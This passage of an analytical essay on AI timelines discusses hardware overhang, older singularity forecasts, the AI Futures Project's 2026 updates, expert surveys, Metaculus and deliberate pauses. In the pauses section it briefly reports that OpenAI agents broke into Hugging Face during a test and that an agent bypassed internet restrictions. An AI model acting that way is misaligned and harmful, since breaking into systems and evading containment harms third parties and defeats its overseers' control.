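If the laboratory's budget stayed level and only the chips improved, by 49 percent a year, the laboratory could run just 7 copies after five years and 54 after ten. A large overhang builds up only if hardware keeps growing quickly while developers are still looking for the software.

### Early and gradual, or late and sudden

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) starts from an argument it attributes to Moravec, Solomonoff and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. According to this argument, computing power greater than a human brain's will become inexpensive within several decades and the software will probably follow within another two decades, so human-level AI will probably arrive before 2060. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of their talk, gives a slower timeline, with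 cheap hardware by 2040, software within 30 years of that, and the explosion therefore by 2070. In both versions, the time allowed for software is a guess.

Critics usually attack that guess, and Shulman and Sandberg looked for evidence on it. Better hardware had clearly helped in chess, computer vision and a few other fields. But since 1970 computing capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, without a comparable gain in AI. Sandberg suggested that progress in AI depended on rare insights and on experiments that take time, so 10,000 people working for one year probably couldn't achieve as much as 1,000 people working for ten.

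They conclude that beliefs about software should affect beliefs about speed. Someone who thinks the software is easy should expect human-level AI early, on the most powerful computer a project can afford. Little capacity would be left for extra copies, so the explosion could at first go no faster than hardware grew. Someone who thinks the software is hard should expect AI late, with a large hardware overhang and a sudden explosion. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for an explosion that is both late and smooth. Salamon (2011) made the similar point that if software is the bottleneck, there may already be enough hardware to run the first human-level AI much faster than human thought.

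A late and smooth explosion is more plausible than Sandberg allowed. Hardware growth could level off before the software is ready, which would keep the overhang small. The software could also arrive in parts, each taking over some of the research, so that no single program causes a sudden jump. If the returns ratio is below 1, even a million copies of the software would give research a large boost that then faded.

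Another objection is that developers already use all the computers they can afford to run the best methods they have, so there may be little spare computing power when a machine researcher arrives. Whether this is right depends on what they use the computers for.

### The order that machine learning has followed

Machine learning needs hardware both to train a model and to run it. The hardware to run a machine researcher probably came early. By Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, one supercomputer had enough arithmetic speed in 2008. The hardware to train a machine researcher has taken longer. Researchers popularised the basic method for training neural networks in 1986, but they needed the GPUs of the 2010s to get much out of it. Since then, developers have produced more capable models about as soon as they could afford to train them. In training, the software came first, and much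 of the pace of progress has depended on hardware.

This supports the objection, since no large stock of AI chips has sat unused for years. But the overhang remains, because the chips that trained a model can then run hundreds of thousands or even millions of copies of it. Shulman and Sandberg expected an early AI to have little spare hardware, but machine learning could produce one with a great deal.

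Heavy use of computing at run time would shrink this surplus. If the first machine researchers needed 1,000 times as many tokens per result as the earlier estimate assumed, 2.9 million copies would do the work of 2,900. Experiments also use the same chips. Tens of thousands of agents already do parts of the research under supervision, so the first complete machine researcher would add to an existing workforce.

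A late and sudden explosion is still possible if current methods never produce some essential ability, such as research taste. If someone found the missing method in ten years, computing would probably be much cheaper by then, and the new method might run on most of the world's chips within months.

### What the older forecasts assumed

Most of the older forecasts combine a trend in hardware with a belief about where the software will come from.

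| Forecast | Date | Main assumption | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff, 1985 | Runaway growth 4.6 to 21.5 years after machines join the research, depending on the budget | Computing gets cheaper in proportion to the number of researchers | Failed in the closest measured case |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Hardware keeps improving, and at least one of several routes works | Hardware has improved, date still open |
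| Moravec, 1998–1999 | Brain-level hardware in cheap machines in the 2020s, robots that rival human intelligence by about 2050 | The brain does about 10¹⁴ operations a second, and software keeps up with hardware | Hardware forecast held for speed, software still open |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Superintelligence by about 2033 | Neuroscience shows how the brain learns | Machine learning has advanced mostly without this |
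| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI in 2029, singularity in 2045 | Computing grows exponentially, and researchers reverse-engineer the brain | Computing has grown, brain research is far behind |
| Allen and Greaves, 2011 | Still an open question at the end of the century | Software requires a theory of cognition | Looks wrong for many abilities, not settled for research |

The assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper has held, although most of the gain has come from parallel chips rather than faster clocks. In 2022 a consumer graphics card costing less than $2,000 could do about 10¹⁴ operations a second, Moravec's figure for the brain, but its memory was far too small to hold a model of a brain.

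Under Solomonoff's equations, the 18-fold increase in research effort on chips should have made progress 18 times as fast, but it only kept the pace roughly constant. The equations therefore give dates that are too early, unless machine researchers find improvements much more easily than people did.

Bostrom and Kurzweil both believed that the software would come from studying the brain, and Allen and Greaves relied on a similar assumption to reach the opposite conclusion. Language models have undermined that assumption for both sides. Kurzweil could still be right about 2029 even though researchers have mapped less than a millionth of a human brain, but the reason would be machine learning rather than the reverse engineering he emphasised.

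Nobody can yet judge the assumption that software for a complete machine researcher will follow soon after cheap hardware. Shulman and Sandberg's two decades, counted from the graphics card of 2022, run until 2042.

Surveys combine forecasts from many people but leave the assumptions behind them unstated. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported median estimates of a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040–2050 and a 90 percent chance by 2075. Respondents gave dates without saying whether they expected hardware or software to be the obstacle, so their answers can't be sorted by that assumption.

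### Forecasts from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, updates its forecasts several times a year. Its main milestone has been the automated coder, an AI that a leading company would keep even if that meant losing all its human software engineers. In April 2026, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

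In August the AI Futures Project estimated the date in three ways, by extrapolating METR's time horizons, AI companies' revenue, and coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes programmers. It gave most weight to uplift. In the simple version of this method, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 at present, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The quantity then has to grow from 1 to 19:

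log₂ 19 × 5 months ≈ 21 months,

or until about May 2028. The starting value matters a lot. A METR study measured an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2, the same calculation takes 33 months.

The three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for each method and acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously drawn towards their existing views. They also changed their full model so that a better algorithm has no effect until developers have used it in training, which lowered the model's estimated probability of very fast progress after the automated coder.

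Three months later the dates moved sharply. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI's contribution alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive.

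They now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. A company with such a system would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Their methods produce a range of dates for the superhuman researcher:

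- Extending the recent trend in research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty.
- Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation gives late 2027.
- Extrapolating how much faster Anthropic's staff say AI makes them gives mid-2028.
- Running the full model and keeping only the cases that match METR's estimate gives a median of February 2027.

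The full model gives the earliest date partly because it allows automation to speed up further progress, which the other three leave out. METR's estimate influenced the forecast most, but it is very imprecise. At the bottom of METR's range, an 80 percent share would mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain mistakes, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion. Their figure of a 1.7-fold speedup is compatible with Anthropic's statement in September that AI had not yet produced a sustained doubling of its pace.

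The *AI 2027* group's dates have moved in both directions. According to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), the group estimated in February that progress had reached about two-thirds of the scenario's pace, and moved the likely arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to between 2029 and 2032. By August they put the pace at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's. In November they calculated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Revising a forecast when the evidence changes is reasonable, but another measurement as imprecise as METR's could move this forecast by a year or more.

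### Panels, surveys and Metaculus

Larger groups give much later dates, mostly for different milestones. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey from April and May. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The median year among superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions, was 2047.

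Metaculus is a forecasting site where anyone can enter a probability and revise it. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reported that early in the year the site's forecast gave AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50 percent chance by 2033. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions showed a median forecast of October 2032 for the "first general AI system". To qualify, a system has to pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioners, assemble a model car, and do well on written and programming tests.

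AI Impacts published the fourth round of its survey of AI researchers in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median forecast of 2042 for high-level machine intelligence, when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024, so its results were 21 months old when published.

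| Forecast | Milestone | Condition | Median or likely date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Probably in 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A system that passes four tests, one of them robotic | None | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Science continues without major disruption | 2042 |
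| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | Better than top professionals in every non-physical occupation | It happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines able to take over every occupation | Science continues without major disruption | 2098 |

### Why the medians are not comparable

A superhuman AI researcher doesn't have to be good at law or accounting, so it could exist years before a system that meets the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. If the AI researcher sets off an intelligence explosion, the broader system should also arrive sooner. An expert who answers 2050 must therefore expect the AI researcher much later than Lifland and colleagues do, or expect it to affect everything else much more slowly, and the published medians don't show which.

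The 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert thinks is 80 percent likely. Multiplying 80 percent by one half gives roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050, and a straight line between the published points puts the 50 percent mark at about 2057. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. The question also asks what other panelists will think, not directly whether AGI will exist. The institute had earlier revised the report in *Introducing LEAP*, its introduction to the panel, after critics pointed out an error involving a question of this kind.

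The wording of a survey question can change forecasts more than years of progress do. In AI Impacts' survey, the forecast date for machines being able to do every occupation is 56 years later than the date for every task. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job. The researchers who ran the survey cannot fully explain the gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the likelihood that people optimistic about AI choose to work on it.

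A survey median also depends on how analysts calculate it. Each respondent to AI Impacts gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both steps call for judgement. The respondents also change between rounds, so some of the shift from 2047 to 2042 could come from who answered. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had 2,778 respondents. The analysis of the 2024 round covers 1,580, and about 10 percent of those invited to that round replied. Researchers at leading AI companies, who see the newest systems first, are probably underrepresented because their employers now publish less.

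Some forecasts don't define AGI. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its predictions with "AGI 2027", and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that nobody will know how to score it. In a poll of 103 researchers described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22 percent said AGI already existed. The poll defined AGI as the ability to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, a much less demanding standard than the Forecasting Research Institute's.

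Most past forecasts of AI progress have been too slow, which gives some reason to prefer the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the public and most experts had expected less than occurred. Todd himself had forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94 percent by September. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was around 2054. OpenAI claimed such a solution in September 2026, although mathematicians have not yet formally validated it. If they do, the respondents who gave 2042 for high-level machine intelligence will have been about 28 years too late on one of the abilities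 it includes.

However, most of Todd's examples are benchmarks or company revenues. Forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic output and employment by now. Their errors elsewhere are good evidence that AI can reach measurable research milestones sooner than panels expect, but weaker evidence that it will soon be able to do every job.

### Chains of conditions and alternative routes

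Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) refuse to tell detailed stories about the future because a story can be improbable even if each step is probable. If an intelligence explosion had six independent conditions, each with an 80 percent chance of being met, the chance of meeting all six would be 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent.

But the conditions are not independent. A machine that already does research as well as a person must be running on adequate hardware, so if the second condition is met, the chance of the first is close to 100 percent. Multiplying by another 80 percent for hardware would count the same doubt twice. Cheap copying and short rounds also mostly affect speed. If the other four conditions each have an 80 percent chance, the chance of meeting all of them is 41 percent, or 51 percent if one of the four is certain given the others.

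Alternative routes work in the opposite direction. Vinge described four, which were AI, computer networks that become intelligent together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. If machine learning has a 70 percent chance of producing a machine researcher, brain emulation 10 percent and some other method 20 percent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

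1 − (0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 78 percent.

These percentages are only for illustration. Having more routes to one condition makes only that condition more likely to be met. If three other conditions each have an 80 percent chance, raising the chance of this one from 70 to 78 percent raises the chance of meeting all four from 36 to 40 percent. The routes may also fail together, since a shortage of capital or a ban on large data centres would hold back both brain emulation and machine learning.

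An intelligence explosion can't start until every necessary condition is met, but one successful route is enough to meet a condition. If two independent conditions each have even odds of being met by 2035, there is a 25 percent chance that both will be met by then. If a single condition can be met by either of two independent routes, each with the same even odds, the chance that it will be met by 2035 is 75 percent. Using the latest of the conditions' median dates as the forecast therefore tends to give a date that is too early, while considering only one route to each condition tends to give one that is too late.

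A detailed scenario such as *AI 2027* describes a long sequence of events, and some of its details have already turned out wrong. In the scenario, China's government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which doesn't appear to have happened. This error is weak evidence about when the first machine researcher will arrive, because that doesn't depend on the merger.

### Deliberate pauses

The AI Futures Project's dates apply only if AI advances as fast as technically feasible. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause, so their forecast for 2027 describes what they expect without one. Metaculus forecasters have to allow for all delays, including political ones, which is another reason for the Metaculus date to be later.

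AI companies paused some of their training in 2026. OpenAI stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks that summer after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In late September, Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reported a broader halt to training, evaluation and tool use for OpenAI's most capable models. Amodei publicly called for slower development that month, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he was open to it, according to a Bloomberg article republished by Insider.gr.

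How long a pause delays the first machine researcher depends on who pauses. If the leading company stops for six months and a rival is three months behind, the delay is at most three months. An industry-wide pause could delay it by six months.

The effect of a pause also depends on what continues during it. If companies stop training for a year but keep installing chips at the recent rate, they will have about 2.5 times as much capacity when they resume, and could then begin runs as large as they would have reached without the pause. They would still have lost a year of lessons from large models. Such a pause creates an overhang of its own, so progress could jump when it ends. A pause that also limited new chips would avoid much of the jump, though researchers could still develop better algorithms to use when training resumed.
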